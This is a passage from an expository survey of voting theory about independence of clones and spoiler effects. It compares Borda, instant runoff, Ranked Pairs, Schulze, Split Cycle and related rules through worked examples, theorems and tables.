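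Under Borda's rule, a clone can help the candidate it resembles instead of hurting it. Suppose 60 voters rank A over B and 40 rank B over A, so A wins by 60 points to 40. If B2 joins and every voter ranks it just below B, B wins with 140 points to A's 120.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, B2 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
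| 40 | B, B2, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Every voter gives B a point for beating B2, but only the 60 who prefer A give A a point for beating B2. This effect is called teaming, and it has no upper limit. If A led B by 90 to 10, adding nine inferior copies of B would make B win by 910 points to 900. B's supporters therefore have a reason to nominate as many copies as they can, as long as voters agree that the copies are slightly worse than B.

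The third kind of failure, crowding, moves the win from one outsider to another. Copeland's rule gives each alternative a point for every head-to-head win and subtracts one for every loss. In the three-person cycle of the previous section, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each has one win and one loss, so all three tie. Suppose everyone places a clone, B2, just below B. A beats both B and B2 and loses to C, so it scores 1. B also scores 1, because it beats C and B2 and loses to A. C beats A but loses to both clones, so it scores −1 and drops out of the tie, which violates the clause for outsiders.

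The effect is clearest with three copies of B that beat one another in a cycle. Each copy then has a score of 0, C has −2, and A wins outright with 2. The copies raise A's score because A beats B, and they lower C's score because C loses to B.

### Instant runoff

In instant runoff, each voter ranks the candidates. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers each of those ballots to its next remaining candidate. The last candidate left wins. Tideman calls this rule the alternative vote, and it is also known as ranked choice voting or single transferable vote (STV). *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) mentions Ireland, Australia and some American states among the places that use this rule or its multi-winner version.

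In the earlier twelve-voter cycle, P's five supporters split three to two between P and its clone, so Q won under plurality with four first places. Instant runoff first removes the clone, which has two first places, and transfers both ballots to P. P then has five first places, Q four and R three, as if the clone had never stood. R is removed next, and its three supporters prefer P to Q, so P wins by 8 to 4.

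This holds for any set of clones. When the rule eliminates a clone, that clone's ballots all pass to other clones for as long as any remain, because no voter ranks an outsider between two clones. The outsiders' totals are therefore the same as they would be with only one clone on the ballot. If the rule eliminates an outsider while several clones remain, that outsider has fewer first places than each of them, and so fewer than all of them together. So the rule eliminates the outsiders in the same order, and the last clone ends up with every ballot that a single clone would have had.

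### Three rules based on majority margins

The other leading rules use only the majority margins. An example from Tideman with 27 voters and five candidates shows how they work. Three of the candidates, V, W and X, form a clone set.

| Result | Majority margin |
|---|---|
| W beats X | 11 |
| V beats W | 9 |
| X beats V | 7 |
| Y beats Z | 5 |
| V, W and X each beat Y | 3 |
| Z beats each of V, W and X | 1 |

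The clones form a cycle among themselves, and each also forms a cycle with Y and Z. If V were the only clone on the ballot, Y would beat Z by 5, V would beat Y by 3 and Z would beat V by 1.

Ranked Pairs, which Tideman introduced in the same paper, goes through the results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless that result contradicts those already accepted. Here it accepts W over X and then V over W. These put V above X, so it skips X over V. It then accepts Y over Z, followed by all three clones over Y. This puts the clones above Z, so it skips Z's narrow wins over them. The final ranking is V, W, X, Y, Z, and V wins. If V were the only clone, the rule would accept Y over Z and V over Y and skip Z over V, so V would still win.

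Clones have equal margins against every outsider, and this keeps them together in the final ranking. Suppose, for contradiction, that some outsiders ended up between two clones. Take the one with the largest margin, won or lost, against the clones. If the clones beat it, we could move the lower clone up to join the higher one. If it beats the clones, we could move the higher clone down. Either move would correct the comparison with that outsider at the expense only of comparisons with smaller margins, and Ranked Pairs never sacrifices a larger margin to save smaller ones. So the clones stay in a block, and the block's position depends on margins that all its members share. (The argument assumes that margins are not tied, which turns out to matter.)

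The Schulze rule, which Markus Schulze published in 2011, also counts indirect wins. A path from one candidate to another is a chain in which each candidate beats the next, and its strength is the smallest margin in the chain. Candidate A finishes ahead of candidate B if the strongest path from A to B is stronger than the strongest path from B to A. A candidate wins if no other candidate finishes ahead of it.

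In Tideman's example, V's path to X through W has margins of 9 and 11, so its strength is 9, while X's direct win over V has a strength of 7. V also finishes ahead of W, because V's direct win has a strength of 9 and W's path back through X has a strength of 7. V reaches Y directly, and Z through Y, with a strength of 3. Any path from Y or Z back to V has to use one of Z's one-vote wins, so its strength is only 1. V therefore finishes ahead of all four other candidates and wins.

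Adding clones cannot create a stronger path between two outsiders. If a path enters the clone set, passes through several clones and leaves, it can leave directly from the first clone it reaches, because all clones have the same margin against any given outsider. This shortcut removes links without adding a weaker one. A path that starts or ends at a clone allows a similar shortcut. Every clone therefore has equally strong paths to and from each outsider, and the contests within the clone set affect only which clone wins.

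*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes a rule that is simpler to describe. It finds every majority cycle, marks the win or wins with the smallest margin in each, and after that discards all the marked wins. The remaining wins count as defeats, and every undefeated candidate wins. In the example, X's win over V has the smallest margin in the clones' own cycle, and Z's wins have the smallest margin in the cycles that include Y and Z. Discarding these wins leaves V as the only undefeated candidate.

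Holliday and Pacuit's proof that clones cannot change the result is similar to the argument for Schulze. Any cycle that contains clones and at least one outsider can be shortened to include just one clone without lowering its smallest margin. Adding clones therefore does not change which wins between clones and outsiders survive.

Unlike Schulze, Split Cycle lets a candidate defeat only those it beats head to head. Holliday and Pacuit think this makes results easier to defend, because it would be hard to explain to a losing candidate's supporters that someone defeated their candidate without a majority over that candidate.

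### Why minimax and Kemeny fail

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. When V is the only clone running, V's worst defeat is by 1 vote, Y's by 3 and Z's by 5, so V wins. When W and X also run, V's worst defeat is by 7, W's by 9 and X's by 11, so Y wins. The clones lose because of their defeats by one another, even though each of them beats Y.

A pair of clones cannot do this under minimax. At least one of the two doesn't lose to the other, so its worst defeat is the same as it would be alone. The failure requires at least three clones with a cycle among them. Tideman thought such cases extremely improbable, and suggested that the simplicity of minimax might be worth the small sacrifice for all but the most sophisticated electorates.

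Kemeny's rule fails for a different reason. In the twelve-voter cycle, the ranking P, Q, R agrees with 22 pairwise preferences and Q, R, P with 20, so P wins. Now replace R, which came last, with three clones. Every comparison with R counts three times:

| Ranking | P against Q | Q against the three Rs | P against the three Rs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, then the Rs | 8 | 27 | 15 | 50 |
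| Q, the Rs, then P | 4 | 27 | 21 | 52 |

(Preferences among the clones add the same amount to both totals.) Copying the last-placed alternative has changed the winner from P to Q.

Borda's and Copeland's rules share this weakness, since they also add up results over all the alternatives. Schulze's path strengths are unaffected because they are built from maxima and minima, which, unlike sums, don't change when an alternative is copied. Minimax also uses an extreme value, but takes it over all of a candidate's contests, including those with its own clones, so clones can change the result. Tideman remarks that it may look inappropriate to give one large margin priority over any number of smaller ones, but that a rule based only on margins seems to need this to be independent of clones.

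### When margins are tied

In 1987 Tideman could prove that Ranked Pairs was independent of clones only when no margin was zero and no two margins were equal, apart from those that clones necessarily share. When margins were tied, any candidate who came top under at least one order of the tied results was a winner. Tideman looked for a case where clones affected the result, found none, conjectured that none existed, and invited readers to look for one.

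Zavist and Tideman then found a counterexample with nine voters and seven candidates, A, B, B2, C, D, E and F, where B and B2 are clones. Ten of the results have a margin of 3. One of them is F's win over A, so A can come first only if the rule skips that result. This requires a chain of accepted wins from A to F, which must go from A to D, D to E, E to one of the clones, and that clone to F.

When both clones are on the ballot, B2 can take the place in the chain while B's win over D places B higher. B can then help A win. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1, and if the rule takes A's and B's wins before C's, it has to skip C's win over A. One possible final ranking is therefore A, B, C, D, E, B2, F, with three outsiders between the clones. If B2 withdraws, B has to take the place in the chain, below E. B can then no longer come between A and C, so C's win over A stands and A cannot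 win.

Letting one voter's ranking settle all the ties fixes this problem. The rule sorts tied results by where this voter ranks the higher candidate in each pair, and then by where they rank the lower one. Zavist and Tideman prove that this makes Ranked Pairs completely independent of clones. The chosen voter, like every other voter, ranks clones next to each other, so this way of breaking ties cannot cause another candidate to end up between them.

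Using one voter's ranking to break ties gives that voter extra influence, which violates the principle that all voters count equally, unless the rule draws the voter at random. Holliday and Pacuit report a suggestion from Tideman that avoids this problem. Under his suggestion, a candidate wins if at least one voter's ranking, used as the tie-breaker, would make that candidate win.

If any voting rule produces a tie, choosing among the tied candidates with equal chances would reward clones, because each extra clone in the tie would raise their combined chance of winning. Tideman proposes drawing a voter at random instead and electing the tied candidate whom that voter ranks highest. Adding clones then does not increase that chance.

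### How much choice the axiom leaves

Freeman and colleagues show that a single-round rule that awards points by position on the ballot, like plurality or Borda, cannot be independent of clones unless it gives every position the same points and so always produces a tie. They then consider runoff scoring rules, which repeatedly eliminate the alternative with the fewest points. Instant runoff is one such rule, with one point for a first place and none for any other place.

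Cloning an alternative pushes everything below it on a ballot down by one place. If neighbouring places in the middle of the ballot carry different numbers of points, this shift can change the order in which a rule eliminates the non-clones. For example, Baldwin's rule eliminates the alternative with the lowest Borda score in each round. Suppose two voters rank the alternatives A, B, C, one ranks them B, C, A and one ranks them C, A, B. Baldwin's rule eliminates C first, and A then beats B by 3 to 1. But if A gains a clone, B and C can tie for the lowest score. If the rule then eliminates B first, C wins or ties for the win.

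So only first and last places can carry special weight. That leaves instant runoff and a few strange rules that reward an alternative when voters rank it last. The strange rules can return a different ranking from the one voters submitted, even when every voter submits the same one.

The full theorem does not assume points at all. It says that instant runoff is the only rule that treats voters and alternatives equally and satisfies the following conditions, along with some mild technical ones:

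- Independence of clones, which here applies to the whole ranking that the rule produces.
- Independence of bottom alternatives: removing the last-placed alternative leaves the ranking of the others as it was. (This follows from the local independence condition of the previous section.)
- Consistency at the bottom: if two separate groups of voters would each put the same alternative last, so would the two groups together.

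The last condition excludes Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle, so the theorem does not show that instant runoff is the only sensible choice. Tideman conjectured a similar result for Ranked Pairs, namely that it was the only margin-based rule that treats voters and alternatives equally, is independent of clones, elects any Condorcet winner, never makes a winner lose because it gained support, and leaves only ties that one more ballot could break. The conjecture is false because Schulze's rule also has all of these properties.

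*Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, 2026) shows that plurality is the only rule that treats all voters equally, treats all alternatives equally, and satisfies both consistency and "1-clone invariance". Consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters have any winners in common, the combined group elects exactly those winners. Under 1-clone invariance, adding a clone must not change the set of winners. This result seems to contradict the discussion above.

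The two results are consistent because Goto's clone is much more limited than Tideman's. Goto's clone sits immediately below the original on every ballot, so no voter ranks it first and the plurality count doesn't change. Tideman's definition lets voters disagree about which clone is better, and clones split the plurality vote only when voters disagree in this way. Borda's rule fails Goto's condition. If two voters prefer X to Y and three prefer Y to X, Y wins by 3 points to 2, but adding a copy of X just below X on every ballot makes X win by 7 to 6.

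Goto also considers the case where a fixed share of voters prefers the original and the rest prefer the clone. Even if a rule only has to preserve the choice among the original alternatives, no point-based rule for four or more alternatives succeeds except the one that always declares a tie. Whether plurality or Borda is safer therefore depends on how voters see the clone. A clone that everyone considers slightly worse than the original does no harm under plurality and helps the original under Borda, but a clone that some voters prefer can split the vote under plurality.

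### What the rules that pass give up

The table compares the rules on five properties. A rule is monotonic if moving a winner up on someone's ballot can never make that winner lose. It is resolvable if adding one ballot can always break a tie in favour of any of the tied winners. The column on Smith-dominated alternatives refers to the previous section's condition that removing an alternative outside the Smith set never changes the result. The entries come from Tideman and from Holliday and Pacuit, except those for Borda and Kemeny on Smith-dominated alternatives, which come from the previous section.

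| Rule | Independent of clones | Elects any Condorcet winner | Monotonic | Independent of Smith-dominated alternatives | Resolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Borda | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copeland | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimax | Only for pairs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kemeny | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instant runoff | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
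| Ranked Pairs | Yes, with the repair for ties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Of the rules unaffected by clones, instant runoff lacks the most other desirable properties. It can eliminate a compromise candidate in the first round because too few voters rank them first, even if that candidate would beat every rival head to head. It is also not monotonic, as an invented election with 17 voters shows.

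| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 6 | K, L, M |
| 5 | M, K, L |
| 4 | L, M, K |
| 2 | L, K, M |

K and L have six first places each and M has five. The rule eliminates M, all five of those ballots go to K, and K wins by 11 to 6. Now suppose the two voters in the last row decide they like K best and move it to the top. K then has eight first places, M five and L four. The rule now eliminates L, its four ballots go to M, and K loses by 9 to 8 because it gained two first places. Freeman and colleagues cite a proof by John Smith that no runoff scoring rule is monotonic, so a different points system would not help.

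Voters can also get a worse result by voting than by staying home. Holliday and Pacuit recount an example in which two people who missed an instant-runoff election later realise that their votes would have elected the candidate they liked least.

Ranked Pairs and Schulze have no gaps in the table, but they share this last problem. Unlike instant runoff, they can also make a winning candidate lose when more voters are added who all rank that candidate first. Holliday and Pacuit consider this a serious fault even if everyone votes sincerely, because the rule responds to unambiguous support in the wrong direction. Split Cycle avoids both problems.

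Split Cycle sometimes leaves more than one winner. Everyone who wins under Ranked Pairs or Schulze also wins under Split Cycle, but a Split Cycle winner can lose under those rules. Holliday and Pacuit simulated very large electorates and found an average of 1.01 winners with four candidates, 1.16 with ten and 1.62 with thirty. A rule that elects the whole Smith set is also independent of clones, but it averaged 4.68 winners with ten candidates and nearly 23 with thirty. The difference between these rules is small with four or five candidates and much larger when a group has to choose among dozens of drafts or responses.

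## Is independence of clones enough to stop spoilers?

A voting rule can satisfy independence of clones and still let an extra candidate change the result in a troubling way. The axiom constrains whether a clone set wins, but not which of its members wins. It also doesn't apply to spoilers that aren't clones, and a spoiler can draw support from another candidate without being ranked next to that candidate on every ballot.

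### Which clone should win?

Berker and colleagues return to the twelve-voter cycle after P has gained a clone, here called P2.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | P, P2, Q, R |
| 2 | P2, P, Q, R |
| 4 | Q, R, P2, P |
| 3 | R, P2, P, Q |

Instant runoff still elects P, as the previous section showed, so the clone did not harm the pair. But nine of the twelve voters prefer P2 to P. Instant runoff never uses seven of those nine preferences, because it eliminates P2 while those voters' ballots still count for Q or R.

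Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier introduced a stricter axiom in 1996, composition consistency, which rules this out. It starts from a clone decomposition, which divides the alternatives into clone sets so that each alternative belongs to exactly one. (An alternative with no clones forms a set by itself.) Replacing each set with a single entry on every ballot gives the summary profile, in which voters rank sets instead of individual alternatives. The rule first chooses among the sets and then chooses again within each winning set. A rule $f$ is composition consistent if this always gives the same winners as one count of the full profile $\sigma$:

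$$f(\sigma) = \bigcup_{K \in f(\sigma^{\mathcal{K}})} f(\sigma|_K)$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ is the decomposition, $\sigma^{\mathcal{K}}$ is the summary profile, and $\sigma|_K$ contains only the voters' rankings of the members of $K$. The equation must hold for every profile and every decomposition.

In the example's summary profile, the pair has five first places, Q has four and R has three. Instant runoff elects the pair, and P2 then beats P 9 to 3. The two-stage count therefore elects P2, but the single count elects P, so instant runoff is not composition consistent.

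It is debatable how serious this fault is. Among the five voters who rank the pair first, P leads P2 by 3 to 2, so a primary for the party's supporters would nominate P, but a primary open to everyone would nominate P2. Composition consistency corresponds to the open primary because it uses every ballot at both stages, including those of people who like neither clone much.

Any composition-consistent rule is also independent of clones. If we treat a clone set $C$ as one entry and every other alternative as a set by itself, an alternative outside $C$ wins the election exactly when it wins in the summary profile, and some clone wins exactly when $C$ does. Removing one of several clones changes only the name of one entry in the summary profile, so it can't change which outside alternatives win or whether some clone wins. The converse is false, because instant runoff is independent of clones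 but not composition-consistent.

### Which rules choose the right clone?

Schulze and Split Cycle fail too. Berker and colleagues give an example with fifteen voters, two clones (H and H2) and two other candidates (G and J). Both clones beat G by 7 votes, G beats J by 5, J beats both clones by 3, and H beats H2 by 1. Since H wins when only the clones are running, H alone should win the election.

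Under Schulze, however, H2 has a path of strength 3 to H through G and J. H's best path to H2 goes through the same two outsiders and is equally strong, so the clones tie even though a majority prefers H to H2. Split Cycle discards H's win over H2 because that win has the smallest margin in the cycle H, H2, G, J, so both clones win under that method too.

Ranked Pairs accepts the clones' wins over G and G's win over J, skips J's wins over the clones, and then accepts H's win over H2, so H is the only winner. This works in general because clones finish next to one another in the final ranking, as the previous section explained. A chain of accepted results from one clone to another through an outsider would put that outsider between them. So only other results within the clone set can make the rule skip a result within it, and the clones finish in the order they would have had without the other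 candidates.

Berker and colleagues prove this for the version that breaks ties using one fixed voter's ranking. Tideman's fairer version, which uses each voter's ranking in turn to break ties, is still independent of clones but not composition consistent. Suppose one voter ranks X, Y, Z and another ranks Z, Y, X. The fairer version elects X and Z. The two-stage count first treats X and Y as one entry, which ties with Z, and then compares X with Y, who also tie, so it elects all three.

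### Building the clone sets into the count

Berker and colleagues also show how to make any rule composition consistent, as long as it treats alternatives alike. This is difficult because clone sets can be nested or overlap. For example, if every voter ranks four parties either from left to right or from right to left, any run of neighbouring parties is a clone set, so the second party shares one set with the first and another with the third.

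A PQ-tree stores all these sets in one diagram. Its leaves are the alternatives, and every branching point groups the leaves below it into a clone set. At a Q-node, each voter ranks the branches in one fixed order or its reverse, as with the four parties. At a P-node, the branches have no such order, and the only combination of them that forms a clone set is all of them together.

The repaired rule starts at the top of the tree and works down. At a P-node, it applies the original rule to the branches, as if each were a single candidate, and continues into the winning branch. At a Q-node, it compares only the first two branches, because the same voters prefer the earlier branch in every pair. If the first branch wins, the rule continues into it. If the second wins, the rule continues into the last branch, which the same majority prefers to all the others. If there is a tie, the rule continues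 into every tied branch at a P-node, or into all the branches at a Q-node.

Repaired plurality elects P2 in the twelve-voter example. P and P2 together have five first places, against four for Q and three for R, and P2 then beats P. The repair also fixes the Kemeny rule's weakness from the previous section, where replacing R with three clones moved the win from P to Q. The repaired rule treats the three clones as one branch, so P wins again.

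The repair doesn't change a rule's result in a profile without clones, and it never changes a composition-consistent rule. If the original rule treats voters equally, elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, or always picks a single winner, so does the repaired rule.

With $n$ voters and $m$ alternatives, building the tree takes at most on the order of $nm^3$ steps. The rule then runs at most $m$ times, each time on at most $\delta$ alternatives, where $\delta$ is the largest number of branches at any P-node (or 2 if there are none). This can save a lot of computation. If 30 responses fall into six clone sets of five, with no further structure, a brute-force Kemeny search over all the responses compares more than $10^{32}$ rankings, while a search over the six sets compares only 720.

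However, a repaired rule can lose some of the original rule's properties. It may not be monotonic even if the original was, because moving a winner up on one ballot can break up a clone set and change the tree. It can also lose independence of Smith-dominated alternatives. Berker and colleagues prove weaker versions of these properties that cover only changes that leave the clone sets intact. They assume that clone sets reflect real similarities and that realistic changes in the votes would not disturb them.

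Tideman's objection to searching for clone sets also applies here, because a single ballot that ranks another candidate between the clones means they are no longer a clone set. Berker and colleagues concede that exact clone sets are unlikely in political elections, but expect the repair to be more useful where the alternatives are AI outputs, which are easy to copy.

No such repair exists for rules that must output a full ranking, if they treat all voters equally and must work for any number of voters. The problem already appears with two voters, one ranking X, Y, Z and the other Z, Y, X. Any two adjacent alternatives on these ballots tie, so a rule that treats voters and alternatives equally must return both orders of the pair.

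If X and Y are grouped together, composition consistency requires the tied rankings to be XYZ, YXZ, ZXY and ZYX, which all keep X and Y adjacent. If Y and Z are grouped together, it requires XYZ, XZY, YZX and ZYX. The rule cannot return both lists. A rule that only names winners can avoid the contradiction by declaring a three-way tie, which fits both groupings. Berker and colleagues note that this problem does not arise with an odd number of voters.

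### When candidates decide whether to run

People who stand for office usually care who wins if they don't, and they may withdraw to change the result. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) study such elections in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*. They call a rule candidate stable if no candidate can get a result they like better by withdrawing while everyone else runs. If each candidate likes their own victory best but may rank the others in any order, only a dictatorship is both candidate stable and certain to elect anyone whom all voters rank first.

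This is closely related to the spoiler problem. If a losing candidate's withdrawal would change the winner, that candidate could prefer the new winner. To escape the theorem, we have to restrict the preferences candidates can have.

Berker and colleagues do this by assuming that candidates want a winner similar to themselves. They define the distance between two candidates as one less than the size of the smallest clone set that contains both. In the twelve-voter example, P and P2 are at distance 1. P2 and Q are at distance 3 because the only clone set containing both is the set of all four candidates.

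Under plurality, P2 should withdraw, because running makes Q win instead of P. Under any single-winner rule that is independent of clones, running is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as withdrawing whatever the other candidates do. Suppose $w$ would win if candidate $c$ stayed out, and consider the smallest clone set that contains them both. If $c$ runs, independence of clones guarantees that the winner is still in this set, and no member of the set is further from $c$ than $w$ is.

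Candidates may not trust this argument, though. Berker and colleagues suggest this may be one reason major American parties still hold primaries before instant-runoff elections, even though a second nominee would not hurt the party's chances. They turn to a stricter standard from the economist Shengwu Li, under which a choice is obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any other choice.

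Running is not obviously dominant for P under instant runoff. If P runs and only Q withdraws, R wins with seven first places out of twelve. If P withdraws and the others run, P2 wins, and P much prefers P2 to R. Q withdraws in the first case and runs in the second, but a nervous candidate may well compare the two anyway.

A composition-consistent rule can avoid the difficulty if it is applied from the top of the PQ-tree down, and candidates decide whether to run only when the process reaches their branching point. By then, P knows that the pair has won. The best outcome for P from withdrawing is that P2 wins, which is also the worst outcome from running. Berker and colleagues prove that running is obviously dominant for every candidate under this procedure. A party could therefore appear on the ballot as a single entry and choose its candidate afterwards, as long as all voters took part in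 that choice.

These results assume that clones want each other to win, which we can't tell from the ballots. Two candidates from opposite political extremes may form a clone set because every voter ranks them last. Running may also cost money, and two candidates from the same party may have to share a campaign budget.

### How hard is it to win by adding clones?

In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) study a campaign manager who can replace any candidate with several clones but can't control how voters rank the clones among themselves. They ask whether the cloning works for some way of ordering the clones, for every way, or with a given probability if each voter orders them at random.

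Under plurality, any candidate with at least one first place can win if its rivals are replaced with enough clones, for some ordering of those clones by the annotators. In the first section's profile of 100 annotators, A had 45 first places, B had 30 and C had 25. C can win if A and B are each replaced with two clones. If each annotator who ranks A or B first picks one of its two clones at random, C wins or ties about 63% of the time. With more clones, a manipulator can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like, but it never reaches 1 because the annotators might all agree on which clone is best.

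A runoff between the top two candidates is also vulnerable to clones. In an election with 17 voters, one candidate has eight first places and three rivals have three each. The candidate would lose a runoff against any of the rivals by 9 to 8. If the candidate gains a clone and the two split their supporters, with four first places each, both reach the runoff and one of them must win.

Under the rule that elects the candidate with the fewest last places, the manipulator can guarantee success by creating more clones than there are voters who rank the original candidate last. At least one clone then gets no last places.

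Under the Borda rule, a campaign can guarantee its candidate a win by cloning a weaker rival. Suppose three voters rank S, T, U, V and one ranks V, T, U, S. S wins with 9 points to T's 8. If three clones replace U, T wins with 16 points to S's 15, however the voters order the clones. This is the teaming effect from the previous section, because everyone ranks U just below T, but here the campaign copies U instead of T.

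Minimax is vulnerable to cloning in theory but much less so in practice. If voters rank the clones in a suitable order, a manipulator can elect any candidate who has at least one supporter against each rival. This requires every clone of a leading candidate to lose very badly to another clone. Elkind and colleagues ran a million simulations in which five voters ranked 20 clones at random, and every clone lost to another by at least 4 to 1 in only one of them. With seven voters, the corresponding pattern never occurred. This supports Tideman's view that minimax's failures with clones are improbable, provided that voters order clones at random.

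A manipulator also has to find the right clones to add. For plurality, the two-candidate runoff, the fewest-last-places rule and minimax, a computer can quickly find the cheapest set that works for at least one way voters might rank the clones. This is also true for Borda if every clone costs the same. If costs differ, the Borda problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Deciding whether cloning can succeed at all is also NP-hard when each voter approves a fixed number of candidates, two or more. NP-hardness is weak protection, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most elections.

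### Spoilers that are not clones

Composition consistency still concerns only clone sets. Holliday and Pacuit use a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, to show that a candidate who isn't in a clone set can also be a spoiler.

| Share of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 37% | Republican, Democrat, Progressive |
| 29% | Democrat, Progressive, Republican |
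| 34% | Progressive, Democrat, Republican |

Instant runoff eliminates the Democrat, and the Progressive then beats the Republican by 63 to 37. Without the Republican, the Democrat would have beaten the Progressive by 66 to 34. The Republican is therefore a spoiler. Instant runoff is independent of clones, but that does not prevent this result because the Republican is not a clone of another candidate.

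In this simplified example, the Democrat and the Progressive happen to form a clone set, because no voter ranks the Republican between them. A repaired instant runoff would first elect the pair and then choose the Democrat from it. But if even one voter ranked the Republican between them, they would no longer be clones, so the repaired rule would count the votes as ordinary instant runoff does, and the Progressive would win.

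Holliday and Pacuit propose two conditions that do not mention clones. Suppose $a$ would win if $b$ were not running, and more voters prefer $a$ to $b$ than $b$ to $a$.

- Immunity to spoilers: when $b$ joins, it must not happen that both $a$ and $b$ lose.
- Immunity to stealers: when $b$ joins, it must not happen that $a$ loses and $b$ wins.

Together they require that $a$ still wins, a condition that Holliday and Pacuit call stability for winners. "Wins" here includes tying with other winners. Instant runoff violates immunity to spoilers in the Burlington example, with the Democrat as $a$ and the Republican as $b$.

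These conditions are much weaker than a ban on all spoilers because they apply only when $a$ beats $b$ head to head. In the original twelve-voter cycle, Split Cycle elects P but would elect R if Q withdrew, so Q is a spoiler in the usual sense. Immunity to spoilers permits this because Q beats R by 9 to 3. Holliday and Pacuit argue that if a majority prefers a newcomer to the previous winner, that is a legitimate reason for the previous winner to lose, even if the newcomer loses too. Without some exception of this kind, Arrow's theorem would again be an obstacle.

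Split Cycle satisfies both conditions. If $a$ wins without $b$, then every head-to-head win over $a$ has the smallest margin in some majority cycle, so the rule discards it. Adding $b$ leaves those cycles and margins unchanged, so the rule still discards the same wins. The only new candidate is $b$, who does not beat $a$, so $a$ remains undefeated.

Ranked Pairs and Schulze do not satisfy them, as the following election shows. It is adapted from an example by Holliday and Pacuit, with margins chosen for illustration.

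| Result | Majority margin |
|---|---|
| A beats B | 11 |
| B beats D | 9 |
| C beats D | 7 |
| D beats A | 5 |
| A beats C | 3 |
| C beats B | 1 |

This election has no clones, because clones have the same margin as each other against any given outsider, and the margins here all differ. So neither independence of clones nor composition consistency applies when a candidate joins or leaves the race.

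Without B, the remaining candidates form a cycle in which A's win over C is the smallest, and all three rules elect C. With B on the ballot, Ranked Pairs accepts the three largest results, skips D's win over A, accepts A's win over C, and elects A. B is a spoiler, because C beats B head to head but loses when B runs.

Schulze elects C from the full list because C's path to A through D has a strength of 5, while A's direct win over C has a strength of only 3. C has stolen the election from A, because A beats C and would win under Schulze if C were not on the list.

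### The price is more ties

Under Split Cycle, A and C both win. Stability for winners requires this because C would win if B were not running and C beats B, while A would win if C were not running and A beats C. The tie does not come from a close vote, since no margin is zero and no two margins are equal.

Holliday and Pacuit report a theorem that a voting rule cannot always name a single winner if it treats voters equally, treats candidates equally and satisfies stability for winners. This is true even when the head-to-head margins are all different and none is zero, and the conflict can arise with as few as four candidates.

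A defender of Ranked Pairs or Schulze could therefore reply that somebody with a claim had to lose in the election above. That reply fails for some five-candidate elections that Holliday and Pacuit also construct, in which only one candidate has such a claim and each of the two rules still elects somebody else.

The table compares the rules on the properties in this section. The last column shows whether a rule produces a single winner when no two totals or margins are tied.

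| Rule | Composition consistent | Immune to spoilers | Immune to stealers | Single winner without ties in the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | No | No | No | Yes |
| Minimax | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Schulze | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ranked Pairs, one voter breaking ties | Yes | No | Yes, if all margins differ | Yes |
| Split Cycle | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smith set | No | Yes | Yes | No |
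| Uncovered set | Yes, in one version | Yes | Yes | No |

The uncovered set has both kinds of protection. In the composition-consistent version, a candidate loses only if some rival beats them and every candidate who beats that rival also beats them. But this rule picks a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner, so it doesn't settle a three-way cycle.

Split Cycle is far more decisive and rarely leaves a tie when there are four candidates. Holliday and Pacuit simulated four-candidate elections in which Schulze and Split Cycle disagreed, and found that Schulze violated a slightly stronger form of stability in at least 89% of them. But the two rules disagree only when Split Cycle leaves a tie and Schulze eliminates at least one of the tied candidates, which is rare with four candidates. In many of these elections, any rule that names one winner has to violate stability.

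When an election fills a single seat, any tie must be broken, and breaking it can bring back the spoiler effect. In the four-candidate election, C wins outright under Split Cycle if B doesn't run. If B runs, C ties with another candidate, and a coin toss would halve C's chance of taking office because of B, whom C beats.

Holliday and Pacuit suggest breaking such ties with a rule called Stable Voting. It elects the undefeated candidate with the largest margin over a rival, counting only margins where the candidate would win if that rival weren't running. A's margin of 11 over B doesn't count, because C would win without B. C's margin of 7 over D doesn't count, because A would win without D. A's margin of 3 over C does count, so A wins, and B still spoils the election for C.

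## How common are near-clones and spoilers in real ballots?

A single ballot can break a clone set, so theorems about clones strictly apply to hardly any public election. The theorems would still be a useful guide if near-clones behaved almost like clones. Delemazure examines whether they do, both in theory and on three collections of real rankings.

### Measuring nearness from rankings

One way to measure how close two alternatives $x$ and $y$ are to being clones is the share of voters who rank at least one outsider between them, here called the separation share. Another is the average number of outsiders between them, or the average gap. This is also the average number of swaps between neighbours that each ballot needs to bring the two together. If $\sigma_i(x)$ is the position of $x$ on voter $i$'s ballot and there are $n$ voters, the two measures are:

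$$\text{separation share} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : |\sigma_i(x)-\sigma_i(y)| > 1\}$$

$$\text{average gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(|\sigma_i(x)-\sigma_i(y)| - 1\right)$$

Both measures are zero for perfect clones, and they are equal when there are three alternatives. On longer ballots they can differ widely. Suppose nine voters out of ten rank two candidates side by side, but the tenth ranks one first and the other last in a field of 100. The separation share is 10%, but the average gap is 9.8.

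Some closeness between alternatives is unavoidable. A ranking of $m$ alternatives contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, of which $m-1$ are neighbours, so the separation share averaged over all pairs is always $(m-2)/m$. With four alternatives this average is $1/2$, so there is always a pair that at least half the voters rank side by side, even if everyone votes at random.

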